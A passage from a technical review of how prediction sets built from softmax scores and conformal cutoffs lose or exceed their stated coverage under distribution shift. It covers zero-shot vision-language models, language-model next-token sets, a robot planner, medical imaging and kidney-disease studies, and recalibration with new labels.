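TPS coverage differs by at most 3 points between the studies, which suggests that the networks were similarly strong. Coverage for APS and the uncorrected rule also differs by at most 4 points, and neither is consistently higher. The comparison spans two studies and uses corrupted images rather than sketches or new breeds, but it agrees with the theory that APS and the uncorrected rule fall short of their target coverage by similar amounts, while TPS falls short by far more.

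### Vision-language models

The networks discussed so far were trained on labelled photographs to choose from a fixed list of labels. A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from images paired with text. To classify a picture, it compares it with a short description of each label, such as "a photo of a dog", and softmax turns the similarity scores into probabilities. Users can write their own list of labels without training the model further, which is called zero-shot classification.

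Some of this work, such as *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, assumes that the calibration examples are exchangeable with the test images, so it doesn't test shift between them. In *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) did test it, using a cutoff set on ImageNet photographs. They trained a final layer on each of several large pretrained models, including CLIP, and tested the result on ImageNet-V2, Sketch, R and A. APS kept its coverage at or near the stated level, but with much larger sets, while RAPS often lost about as much coverage as TPS. They recommend APS for models of this kind.

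Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested that recommendation on the zero-shot models CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. They calibrated on 25,000 ImageNet photographs at the 90% level and averaged the results over ten splits. For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, they limited both calibration and testing to the 200 categories in each collection. The table gives APS coverage.

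| Model | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 88.8% | 86.1% | 90.1% | 81.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 87.1% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 64.9% |
| SigLIP | 87.7% | 86.4% | 90.5% | 73.9% |

APS performed well on three of the four collections, but its coverage on ImageNet-A varied greatly between models. It was best with CLIP, so a study that used CLIP as its main vision-language model would overstate how dependable APS is with the other two models.

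The 86% on sketches is far above the 64% that Yilmaz and Heckel found for APS. The most likely reason is that the vision-language models were trained on enormous collections of images and text that included drawings, even though the cutoff was set without sketches. The same images can therefore be a severe shift for one network and a mild one for another.

Averaged over all three models and four collections, TPS sets contained the true label 69.8% of the time with 2.0 labels per set, RAPS sets 81.8% with 4.3 labels, and APS sets 84.2% with 9.6. RAPS came much closer to APS's coverage here than on sketches in the tests by Yilmaz and Heckel, probably in part because Sharma and Dutta used a light penalty of 0.01 per label. How much coverage RAPS loses depends on the penalty as well as on the data.

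Larger models had higher coverage on some shifts. SigLIP's APS coverage on ImageNet-A rose from 74% to 88% between the smallest and largest versions, as its accuracy rose from 44% to 80%. On sketches, coverage stayed between 85% and 87% for every size of all three models. CLIP's accuracy there rose from 48% to 61%, but the improvement again led to smaller sets (from 26.7 labels to 15.2) rather than higher coverage.

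Users of zero-shot models can add labels after calibration, which causes a kind of shift that fixed classifiers don't allow. Sharma and Dutta calibrated with a limited list and then added 750 labels, none of which was the true label of any test image. TPS coverage fell from 90% to between 78% and 80%, because softmax divided the probability among more labels and the true one often dropped below the cutoff. APS lost at most 3.7 points, because its score counts only the labels ranked above the true one and most of the added labels ranked below it. The uncorrected rule should behave like APS, because it uses the same running total.

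SigLIP's own scores come from a sigmoid function, which rates each label separately, so they don't sum to one. With these scores, APS returned an average of 568 labels on ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 5 after Sharma and Dutta applied softmax to the raw outputs. The uncorrected rule makes no sense on sigmoid scores either. If all the scores summed to less than 0.9, for example, its 90% list would never reach the stopping point.

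### Averages that hide whole categories

The 86% coverage on sketches is an average over 1,000 categories, and Sharma and Dutta found very large differences in coverage between categories. Between 10% and 12% of the categories had less than 70% coverage, and the worst had 0%. With about 50 sketches per category, a category with a true coverage of 90% would almost never fall below 70% by chance.

Misclassified images account for most of the gap. The sets contained the true label for 97% to 99% of the sketches that the model classified correctly, but for only 65% to 75% of those it misclassified. Categories with mostly misclassified sketches therefore had very low coverage. CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs of a category was almost uncorrelated with its coverage on sketches of that category (correlation 0.14), so testing on photographs would not have revealed which categories were at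 risk.

Raising the stated level from 90% to 99.9% did little for the worst category in Sharma and Dutta's test of CLIP on sketches. Average coverage reached 99.8%, but coverage for the worst category was still only 31%, even though the prediction sets contained an average of 453 of the 1,000 labels.

Even APS sets with more than 100 labels contained the true label for only 59% to 85% of the sketches they were made for, depending on the model. Angelopoulos and colleagues had found 97% coverage for ResNet-152's APS sets of that size on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The models differ, but someone who had learned from familiar photographs to trust the largest sets could be badly wrong about sketches.

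A cutoff can carry over safely to new data if it was calibrated on harder data. When Sharma and Dutta calibrated cutoffs on ImageNet-Sketch, the prediction sets contained the true label for 91% to 92% of ImageNet-V2 images. Cutoffs calibrated on ImageNet-V2 did so for only 88% to 89% of the sketches. But they knew which dataset was harder because they had labels for both.

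## Language models and robot planners: the error can run in either direction

Top-p sampling builds a softmax-threshold set for every token a language model generates, drawing on a vocabulary that often has 50,000 tokens or more. In most of the image experiments, softmax-threshold sets met their stated coverage level on familiar data and fell short of it on altered data. With language models, coverage can be above or below the stated level even on unaltered data.

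Researchers measure the coverage of top-p sets on text written by people, because there is no correct next word when a model writes freely. They feed the model a passage one token at a time and count how often the passage's next token is in the model's set. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the example of the prompt "My name", after which GPT-2 assigns "is" a probability of 0.96. A 95% set then contains only "is", so the test counts a miss if the passage continues with "was", which is also good English. Such misses are consistent with correct probabilities as long as they occur only 4% of the time.

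### The next word in real text

In *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) tested OPT language models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia, which gave 245,923 lists of next-word probabilities. For each list, they added up the probabilities from the most likely word down to the actual next word. They then used split conformal prediction on these totals to find the cutoff for each stated level. They call a model overconfident if this cutoff is above the stated level.

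By this measure every OPT model was overconfident at every level, and larger models were moderately worse. Ravfogel and colleagues also sorted the cases into ten equal groups by entropy, which is low when a few words hold most of the probability. Overconfidence was greatest at low entropy. It was especially strong for function words such as "the" and "of", because the model concentrated its probability on a few of them while the real text varied more. Neighbouring words depend on each other, which breaks the assumption behind the conformal guarantee, but an analysis with one word per sentence gave similar results.

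However, a cutoff above the stated level doesn't prove that top-p sets contain the actual word less often than stated. The running total in this test includes the actual word's own probability. Suppose a model gives "is" 96% after "My name", and "is" follows 96% of the time. The model's 90% set, {is}, then covers 96% of cases. But every recorded total is at least 0.96, so the conformal cutoff is too, and the model looks overconfident even though its probabilities are correct. This effect is strongest at low entropy, and it would increase with model size if larger models are more certain. Perfectly calibrated models could show part of the same pattern.

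In *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024) measured coverage directly for two OPT models on web text and two sizes of the translation model M2M100 on translations into English. The table gives their results for plain top-p sets at the 90% level. They also divided the sets into 75 groups by size, and the last column gives the lowest coverage of any group.

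| Model and text | Coverage | Average set size, as a share of the vocabulary | Coverage in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 89.1% | 5% | 71% |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 89.5% | 5% | 0% |
| M2M100, 400 million, from German | 92.1% | 48% | 25% |
| M2M100, 400 million, from Japanese | 92.6% | 54% | 41% |
| M2M100, 1.2 billion, from German | 83.4% | 38% | 0% |
| M2M100, 1.2 billion, from Japanese | 79.6% | 42% | 3% |

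Average coverage for both OPT models was within a point of the stated level, so any overconfidence had little effect on it. On the same sentences, the smaller of the two translation models over-covered by 2 to 3 points and the larger one under-covered by 7 to 10. Someone who checked the smaller model and then switched to the larger one would have gone from a small safety margin to about twice the accepted number of misses.

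The group with 0% coverage for the larger OPT model must have been very small, because the average shortfall, weighted by the number of cases in each group, was only about 1 point. For the larger translation model, the weighted shortfall was 8 to 10 points.

Ulmer and colleagues also tested the calibrated method of Ravfogel and colleagues, which uses a separate cutoff for each entropy group. With cutoffs calibrated on Wikipedia, its prediction sets for web text included the actual next word 99% of the time, but they contained about 90% of the vocabulary. Counting the actual word's probability in the score raises the cutoffs, which probably explains part of the excess size.

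Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, found a similarly high cutoff for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, when it predicted the first token of answers to reading questions. A target of 90% coverage required a cutoff of 0.985 and sets averaging 847 tokens. Their score also includes the true token's own probability, so the high cutoff suggests, but doesn't prove, that plain top-p sets under-cover. With a reduced vocabulary and a lower temperature, their calibrated sets averaged 4.3 tokens and covered 89.7% of the answers. The same settings covered 88.4% on Wikipedia text. These results need some caution because two of their other calibrated versions covered only 76% and 72% on data like the calibration data, where conformal prediction should have given about 90%.

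Miscalibration seems to matter little for the quality of generated text. Ravfogel and colleagues had a model continue 1,000 web-text prompts using plain and calibrated prediction sets. On MAUVE, which measures similarity to human writing, plain sets scored 0.920 and calibrated ones 0.933. On BERTScore, another quality measure, plain sets scored 0.843 and calibrated ones 0.840.

### Tweets, hospital records and added noise

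Ulmer's thesis, *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), tests uncorrected 95% sets on text from new sources. One task was to label names in Danish news articles and then in tweets. Another was to label parts of speech in Finnish text, first from the training sources and then from hospital records, online forums, tweets and poetry. The table gives results for two versions of BERT, a pretrained language network. One averages repeated predictions made with dropout, and the other, DDU, makes a single prediction. Each cell gives the result on familiar text, then on new text.

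| Task and network | Accuracy | Coverage | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish names, dropout | 94% → 89% | 99% → 98% | 2.3 → 3.9 |
| Danish names, DDU | 92% → 89% | 99% → 99% | 3.5 → 4.0 |
| Finnish parts of speech, dropout | 87% → 81% | 99% → 99% | 4.7 → 5.2 |
| Finnish parts of speech, DDU | 87% → 81% | 94% → 91% | 2.2 → 2.3 |

The shift in the Finnish task lowered both networks' accuracy by 6 points. The dropout network's sets still contained the true label more than 95% of the time because they listed about five labels per word, while DDU's listed about two and fell further below 95%. DDU did worse on an English task, sorting voice commands by purpose. Its sets there averaged 1.5 labels and covered only 82% of familiar examples, a larger shortfall than the Finnish shift caused, even though these examples involved no shift.

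The high average coverage in the Danish results could hide frequent misses on names. Most words in a sentence aren't names, so a set containing the "not a name" label is usually right. The dropout network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that here gives every label equal weight, was only 0.29 on news and 0.17 on tweets.

Ulmer and colleagues also tested next-word sets under an artificial shift, adding random noise to the numbers that represent words inside the model. This leaves the text and its correct next word unchanged. In text generation, plain top-p sets stayed about the same size and coverage fell, even at the lowest noise level. In the image experiments, corruption enlarged the sets, but not enough to maintain coverage.

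Ulmer and colleagues compared top-p with a conformal method that looks up 100 similar earlier contexts for each new word and sets the cutoff from their scores, giving more weight to the closest ones. Without noise, the conformal method covered between 93.5% and 96.9% of next words in web text, slightly above the 90% target. When they added noise, its sets grew and coverage stayed close to the target. But real changes of topic or style may not resemble random noise, and they say that nobody can know in advance how much a new shift will reduce coverage.

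### A robot with five options

KnowNo, the robot planner of Ren and colleagues, asks a person for help when its prediction set holds more than one option. Its language model takes the person's instruction, a description of the objects and a few examples, and generates four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", then shuffles the options and labels them A to E. The model's probabilities for these letters become the scores.

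If the person always answers correctly, the plan fails only when the set leaves out every correct option. With one decision and one correct option, the plan's success rate therefore equals coverage. KnowNo uses TPS with a cutoff from 400 labelled scenarios, while Simple Set is the uncorrected softmax-threshold rule.

Ren and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls in response to three kinds of unclear instruction. Some described an object vaguely, such as "the grass-colored block", some gave a vague number, such as "a few blocks", and some gave a vague position, such as "next to the bowl", when the person had a particular side in mind. With a stated level of 85% and 200 trials of each kind, Simple Set missed the level by more on the more ambiguous kinds of instruction, so no single adjustment to the stated level would have corrected all three. KnowNo came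 closest to 85% overall.

Ren and colleagues then tested both rules on real robots. In one task, an arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a person's tastes, only some of which appeared in the prompt. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched, stored or threw away objects. To compare the rules at equal plan success, they first used simulation to find the stated level at which Simple Set matched KnowNo.

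| Task | Rule | Stated level | Plan success | Decisions with a request for help | Options per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 58% | 1.72 |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 58% | 76% | 72% | 2.04 |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 67% | 2.22 |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 76% | 87% | 81% | 2.38 |

In the sorting task, Simple Set's plans succeeded 18 points more often than the stated level. When Ren and colleagues set the level to 75%, the robot asked for help in 87% of steps. A user who wanted 75% success would have answered far more questions than necessary.

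Simple Set was even more cautious than the sorting figures suggest, because its stated level of 58% applies to each step, while KnowNo's 75% applies to a whole trial. If sorting three foods takes three independent steps, Simple Set's 76% success per trial requires about 91% success per step.

### Why the planner asked too often

The coverage identity implies that sets over-cover when overshoot exceeds in-set overconfidence. Ren and colleagues don't analyse what causes the excess coverage, but their set-up and results suggest two reasons.

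Overshoot can be much larger with few options and a low stated level. If the top two options have probabilities of 45% and 35%, a 58% set must include both, which brings its total to 80%, an overshoot of 22 points. At the 90% level, overshoot can never exceed 10 points. Overshoot is usually much smaller for next-word sets that end among thousands of unlikely tokens, since each adds very little.

The model was also probably underconfident in its top option. Under Simple Set, the robot asks for help unless the top option alone reaches the stated level. It asked in 72% of steps at the 58% level and in 87% at the 75% level, so the top option had a probability below 58% in 72% of steps and at least 75% in only 13%. Its average probability was therefore at most about 66%. But a robot that always followed the top option without asking for help planned 41% of trials correctly, or about 74% of steps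 under the same three-step assumption. This comparison is rough because it combines figures from different runs.

The model may have seemed underconfident because several options were often correct. When three foods are left to place, putting any of them on its proper plate is an acceptable next step, but softmax divides the probability among these moves. If the model gives two correct moves 35% each, a set containing just one of them is successful, although its stated probability is only 35%. In-set overconfidence, measured against the chance that the set contains an acceptable option, is then strongly negative. In one kitchen scenario, tea, RedBull and Pepsi were on the counter, and a person asked for something to drink. KnowNo listed only the tea, so the robot could fetch it, while Simple Set also listed "an option not listed here", so the robot had to ask.

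The same language model could also cause under-coverage. Ren and colleagues noticed that it favoured the top drawer over the middle one when an instruction did not specify which drawer. Suppose it gives the top drawer 90% probability, but people mean the two drawers equally often. A 90% set would then contain only the top drawer and miss the intended one half the time. Whether Simple Set's coverage is too high or too low therefore depends on whether the model spreads probability over several correct answers or favours one of several possible meanings.

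Ren and colleagues calibrated KnowNo on scenarios from the same setting as each test. Their experiments show how differently the uncorrected rule behaves across settings, but the researchers didn't test a cutoff from one setting in another. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a later method that fine-tunes language models for robot planning, also guarantees coverage only for missions from the same distribution as its calibration missions.

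### Changing the model's settings after calibration

A cutoff can become outdated even if the questions stay the same. People who run language models often change the temperature or use quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Both change the softmax probabilities without further training.

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured the effect on eight language models with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They calibrated a TPS cutoff at the 90% level for each of 12 settings, which combined three levels of precision with four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2). They then applied all 12 cutoffs to models running at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. The table gives average coverage over the eight models.

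| Task | Cutoff from the same setting | Average over the 11 other cutoffs | Worst other cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, hard exam questions | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday questions | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14, sorting encyclopedia entries | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions, choosing phone functions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

For example, suppose a model's raw outputs for four answers are 3, 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 2, softmax gives them probabilities of 46%, 28%, 17% and 10%. At 0.5, the probabilities are 86%, 12%, 2% and 0.2%. A cutoff of 15% calibrated at the higher temperature includes three answers at that temperature but only one at the lower temperature. The ranking is the same, but the cutoff no longer suits the probabilities.

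On MMLU-Pro, the models' uncertainty was so high that prediction sets needed six to eight options to reach 90% coverage. At a low temperature, most of those options fell below cutoffs calibrated at higher temperatures. For Mistral-7B, the average set had 7.2 options and 91% coverage with a cutoff calibrated at the same low temperature, but only 4.0 options and 65% coverage with the higher-temperature cutoffs.

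Coverage can also rise. For Qwen2.5-7B on DBPedia-14, it was 91% with the matching cutoff and averaged 95% with the others. With the matching cutoff, this model's prediction sets averaged only 0.92 labels, so some were empty. The top label was usually correct here, and lowering the temperature raises its probability, so more top labels probably passed the old cutoffs.

Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that changing either the temperature or the precision is enough to cause such errors, but their averages don't fully separate the two effects. When they fixed the precision or the temperature in use, they still included cutoffs calibrated at other values of that setting. In the table above, nine of the 11 other cutoffs came from a different temperature, so most of the comparisons involve a temperature change.

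They found the same general pattern with APS and RAPS. They didn't test the uncorrected rule, but its sets also shrink as the temperature falls, so those sets can't generally have the stated coverage at every temperature.

### Which guarantees survive

Doula and Mühlhäuser describe three situations in which a guarantee still holds, as long as the questions keep coming from the same source as the calibration questions.

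- If the settings in use are fixed and known, a cutoff calibrated with those settings keeps its ordinary guarantee.
- If people use several settings in stable proportions, a cutoff calibrated on the same mixture guarantees average coverage over the mixture, but coverage under any one setting may be lower.
- If the setting is unknown but belongs to a known list, one can calibrate a cutoff for every setting on the list and use the most permissive. This guarantees at least the stated coverage under each of them.

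The most permissive cutoff can make the sets much larger. For Gemma-2-2B on DBPedia-14, it increased the average set size from 3.5 to 6.0 labels, out of 14. Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried estimating the current setting from the model's probabilities and using that estimate to choose a cutoff. They allowed 5% for errors in the estimate and 5% for missed labels, which preserves 90% coverage on average. For Qwen2.5-3B on MMLU-Pro, the resulting sets averaged 9.5 options, nearly the whole list.

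The eight models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, whose losses may be different. But any model's scores can change with its settings, and the conformal guarantee no longer applies when they do.

Further training also changes the scores. *C-GRPO* (2026), which describes a way to train language models using conformal cutoffs, recommends recalibrating each saved version of the model on labelled examples from the task it will perform.

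## Clinical data from other sites and people who rely on the sets

Doctors already work with lists of possible diagnoses, so medicine is an obvious use for prediction sets. Distribution shift is hard to avoid in medicine because two hospitals rarely have the same scanners or mix of patients. However, a non-exhaustive search found no medical studies that tested uncorrected softmax-threshold sets on another hospital's patients.

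Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, came closest to testing softmax-threshold sets on clinical data from another site. They compared these sets with conformal ones, including adaptive prediction sets (APS), on 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions, and measured how much coverage differed between six skin types. At the 90% level, their disparity measure was 2.6 points for both softmax-threshold sets and APS. At the 50% level, it was 8.0 points for softmax-threshold sets and 5.9 for APS. All the photographs came from one collection, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a new clinic's patients differ from those in the training data.

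For other sites, the evidence concerns calibrated sets, of which APS sets are the closest to softmax-threshold ones.

### Calibrated sets in other hospitals

Radiologists rate breast density in four categories, partly because dense tissue can hide tumours. Lu, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography*, trained and calibrated a system on part of a collection of 108,230 mammograms from 33 sites. They tested it on 8,603 mammograms from Massachusetts General Hospital. With several networks, TPS coverage fell further below its target there than on the original collection, even though the sets were larger.

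Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) give exact figures for a similar test in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*. Their networks graded diabetic damage in photographs of the retina from 0 (none) to 4 (most advanced). They calibrated the cutoffs on 366 images from APTOS, an Indian collection, and tested them on 455 images from IDRiD, which came from another Indian eye clinic. The table shows results at the 90% level, and its last column covers the 84 IDRiD images with grade 3 (severe).

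| Network and method | Coverage, APTOS | Coverage, IDRiD | Grades per set | Coverage of severe cases, IDRiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, TPS | 90.5% | 65.7% | 1.20 → 1.39 | 30% |
| EfficientNet-B0, APS | 92.8% | 71.0% | 1.36 → 1.65 | 43% |
| ResNet-50, TPS | 91.7% | 68.4% | 1.33 → 1.66 | 45% |
| ResNet-50, APS | 95.4% | 81.4% | 1.66 → 2.34 | 64% |

As with altered photographs, the sets grew too little to maintain coverage, and APS lost less coverage than TPS. The averages don't show how poor coverage was for severe cases, where a missed grade could delay treatment. Hasan and colleagues repeated the test with a vision transformer on 1,744 images from a third collection, Messidor-2. APS coverage there was 63%, down from 92% on APTOS.

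Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, used the records of 73,718 intensive-care patients to test models moved between US hospitals. When the models predicted whether patients would die, ordinary conformal sets failed to reach 90% coverage in 63% of the tests. (The paper calls these sets "naive", although their cutoff is calibrated.) Because coverage varies with the calibration sample, up to about half the tests could fall below 90% even between identical hospitals. The size of the shortfall, which ranged from 1 to 30 percentage points, is better evidence of a problem than the failure rate.

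### When only the frequency of disease changes

Hospitals also differ in how common each disease is among their patients. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested the effect of this on tissue images with and without tumours. They trained networks on images from three clinics and calibrated APS on 1,000 held-out images. Coverage met its target on new images from the same clinics but fell short on images from two others. When they resampled the original clinics' test images to change the proportion with tumours, coverage missed its target again, although the images themselves were unchanged.

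This can happen because the guaranteed coverage is an average over both classes. Suppose 10% of the calibration images show a tumour, and the sets cover 95% of the healthy images but only 45% of the tumours. Average coverage is then

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 45% = 90%

Now suppose a cancer centre uses the same system and half its images show a tumour. If the images within each class look the same as before, the sets still cover 95% of the healthy ones and 45% of the tumours. The average becomes

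0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 45% = 70%

At a screening clinic where only 2% of images show a tumour, average coverage would instead rise to 94%. The change in average coverage equals the change in the tumour share multiplied by the difference in coverage between the two classes. Average coverage would stay at 90% at every site if the sets covered both classes equally well. The same calculation applies to softmax-threshold sets, since their cutoff is fixed too.

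Unequal coverage of this kind occurs in real data. Mehrtens and colleagues also calibrated APS on photographs of seven skin conditions. Average coverage met the target, but coverage was too high for ordinary moles and too low for the other six conditions, including melanoma. A clinic with a larger share of melanoma cases than the calibration data should therefore expect lower average coverage.

Disease frequency probably explains part of the lost coverage in the retina study. Severe cases made up about 5% of the APTOS training images but 18% of IDRiD, and the sets missed the true label most often for these cases. Disease frequency can't explain the whole loss on Messidor-2, where severe cases were slightly rarer than in APTOS. If only the mix of grades had changed, the total variation bound would limit the loss there to about 15 points, but coverage fell by 29. Differences in the cameras,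 the patients or the way experts assigned grades must also have contributed, but the study can't separate their effects because they all changed together.

### A kidney disease test with 97 patients

The largest loss of coverage occurred in a much smaller study. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five standard classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease from 24 measurements and medical facts. The data covered 400 patients of a hospital in Vellore, India, 62.5% of whom had the disease. Eniolade used 279 patients for training, 60 for calibrating a TPS cutoff at the 90% level and 61 for testing.

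The second cohort had 97 patients from a Boston hospital, of whom 23 had kidney disease and 74 did not.

| Classifier | Coverage, Vellore | Coverage, Boston | Labels per set, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.3% | 23.7% | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 96.7% | 20.6% | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 96.7% | 22.7% | 0.47 |
| Support vector machine | 91.8% | 21.6% | 0.94 |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 24.7% | 0.99 |

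Four of the five classifiers met the 90% level in Vellore, and none reached 30% in Boston. Eniolade attributes the one miss in Vellore to logistic regression's poor probabilities, but the conformal guarantee doesn't depend on good probabilities. With so few patients, chance is a more likely explanation. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the clinical relevance of the usual guarantee for this reason.

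Chance can't explain the Boston results, because with 97 patients, a method whose true coverage was 90% would almost never score below 80%. Logistic regression gave every Boston patient a set with one label, and its coverage of 23.7% equals the share of patients who had the disease, so it probably labelled all 97 as ill.

With the same probabilities, uncorrected softmax-threshold sets would have contained the true label for these patients at least as often as the calibrated sets did. None of the calibrated sets contained both labels, so each held the top label or nothing, and a softmax-threshold set always contains the top label. The size of any improvement depends on how many of the softmax-threshold sets would also have included the second label.

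Besides disease frequency, the two cohorts differed in which variables were recorded and how patients were labelled. Seven of the 24 variables, including appetite and several urine tests, were missing from the Boston records. Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Vellore training data, so they carried no information about the Boston patients. The Vellore data came with a diagnosis, whereas Eniolade labelled the Boston patients by estimating kidney function from their blood creatinine during one hospital admission. Doctors normally call kidney disease chronic only after at least three months, so some of the 23 may have had a temporary problem.

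Disease frequency wasn't the only cause. In Vellore, every classifier gave every ill test patient a higher risk score than every healthy one. In Boston, a randomly chosen ill patient scored higher than a randomly chosen healthy one only 48% to 58% of the time, which is close to chance. A difference in the number of ill patients alone would not cause this drop.

The study shows that a calibrated cutoff can fail completely on real patient records, but Eniolade calls it a stress test and says that it does not estimate performance in any real clinic. The Boston records are a demonstration sample released for software development and workshops. They include only 23 ill patients, so each one changes the measured coverage of that group by more than 4 percentage points. A hospital that intended to use the system could also measure the seven missing variables.

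### What missed labels and long lists cost the user

The harm from a missing label depends on how the user would have acted on it. Clinicians interviewed by Lu and colleagues for their skin study described stroke patients who may need a clot-dissolving drug. Doctors first use a scan to rule out bleeding in the brain, which the drug would make worse. A prediction set that wrongly left out bleeding could lead to the wrong treatment.

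Sets can also be too long to be useful. In the mammography study, Lu and colleagues tried discarding every 95% set that listed all four density categories, since such a set gives the radiologist no information. This removed 56% of the predictions. In the tumour task, which has only two labels, a set containing both is equally uninformative. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets for images of cervical cells with labels from several experts and found that the sets often included unlikely classes.

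None of these studies measured how the sets affected people's decisions. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) did, using ordinary photographs. In the study, 600 people recruited online each labeled 16 ImageNet pictures, choosing from 1,000 labels and earning a bonus for each correct answer. Four of the pictures were unaltered, and 12 had severe blur, snow or frost added. One group worked without help. The others saw the network's top label, its top ten labels or a RAPS set calibrated at the 95% level on unaltered pictures. The first two displays also showed softmax probabilities.

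The researchers called a picture easy or hard according to how much probability the network gave its true label. Jessica Hullman, a co-author, reported in a 2024 blog post that the sets averaged about 11 labels for easy unaltered pictures and 30 for hard ones. For altered pictures, the averages were about 17 for easy and 61 for hard. The table shows how often people chose the right label. Its last two rows are estimates from the study's statistical model.

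| Pictures | No help | Top label | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unaltered | 53% | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| All altered | 38% | 59% | 59% | 63% |
| Altered and hard, sets of about 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Altered and hard, sets of about 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Prediction sets had a small advantage on altered pictures and none on unaltered ones. The sets of about 91 labels contained the true label 90% of the time, but people who saw them did no better than people without help. On easy altered pictures, all three displays always contained the true label, but people chose it 80% of the time when they saw a prediction set and 90% when they saw only the top label. The length of the sets may not be the only reason people did worse with them, because the sets were also shown without probabilities.

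The study provides less evidence about under-coverage. Across 25,000 pictures with each type of alteration, coverage ranged from 91% for one kind of blur to 72% for another. But coverage was 95% on the altered pictures that Zhang and colleagues selected for the experiment, so the sets people saw were as reliable as promised. Hullman writes that the study would ideally have included cases where the stated coverage was false.

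The top-ten lists give some idea of what would happen in such cases. For the hard altered pictures in the last row of the table, these lists contained the true label only 20% of the time, and people who used them scored 22 points lower than people without help. In the row above, the lists contained the true label 60% of the time and raised accuracy by 12 points. So a list that often misses the true label can still help people who would do badly alone, but one that misses it more often can mislead people who would have done better without it. People might trust a bad list more if it came with a stated level of 95%. Nearly half the people who saw prediction sets always chose their answers for altered pictures from the sets, so they were wrong whenever the true label was missing.

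Doctors might rely on the sets less, since they have medical training and know things about the patient that aren't in the network's input. But they could also misread the stated level. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that people sometimes take it as the chance that one patient's set is right, when it is an average over many patients. They also note that a prediction set doesn't show how credible each of its labels is. A doctor who sees three possible skin diseases in a set still has to decide which to test for first.

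## Experiments that reset the cutoff for the new conditions

If an old cutoff can't be trusted, people can choose a new one using data from the new setting. Labelled examples work best. Unlabelled inputs are easier to collect, but they lead to a trustworthy cutoff only if we also know something about what has changed.

### With labelled examples

Given a labeled sample of the new data, one can repeat split conformal prediction on it. The guarantee then holds for later inputs from the same source, but not if conditions keep changing.

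A single overall cutoff needs few labels. With 29 labeled cases, setting the cutoff at the highest score covers at least 90% of later cases with 95% confidence. This fails only if all 29 scores fall below the 90th percentile of all scores, which has a probability of 0.9^29, or 4.7%.

Separate cutoffs for each class prevent common classes from hiding failures on rare ones, but they need far more labels. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labels it takes to be 95% confident that every class reaches 90% coverage. With 60 classes, they allow each class a failure probability of 0.05/120, or about 0.00042. If each class has m labels, 0.9^m has to fall below that value, which takes 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. With 345 classes, it takes 91 per class, or 31,395 in total.

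Random sampling makes this worse, because nobody can pick out examples of a rare class before labelling them. Han and colleagues simulated 31,395 random draws from 345 classes, where the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. On average, 59% of the classes still had too few examples for a usable cutoff, so their labels would have to appear in every list.

Even with enough labels to set a cutoff, the sets can be large. Han and colleagues used recordings of people performing 60 kinds of action, with different people in the old and new data. With 79 labels per class, the sets with the 95% guarantee were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary conformal cutoffs for each class, and with 149 they were 2.3 times as large. Halving the acceptable error in the cutoff requires about four times as many labels.

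A very small new sample can set worse cutoffs than a large old one. With 19 newly labeled examples per class, ordinary conformal cutoffs averaged 76% coverage over the six weakest classes, with 7.0 labels per set. Cutoffs from the old data averaged 79% on the same measure, with 4.6 labels per set. The new sample became the better choice at about 42 examples per class.

### Correct on average, wrong on the hardest inputs

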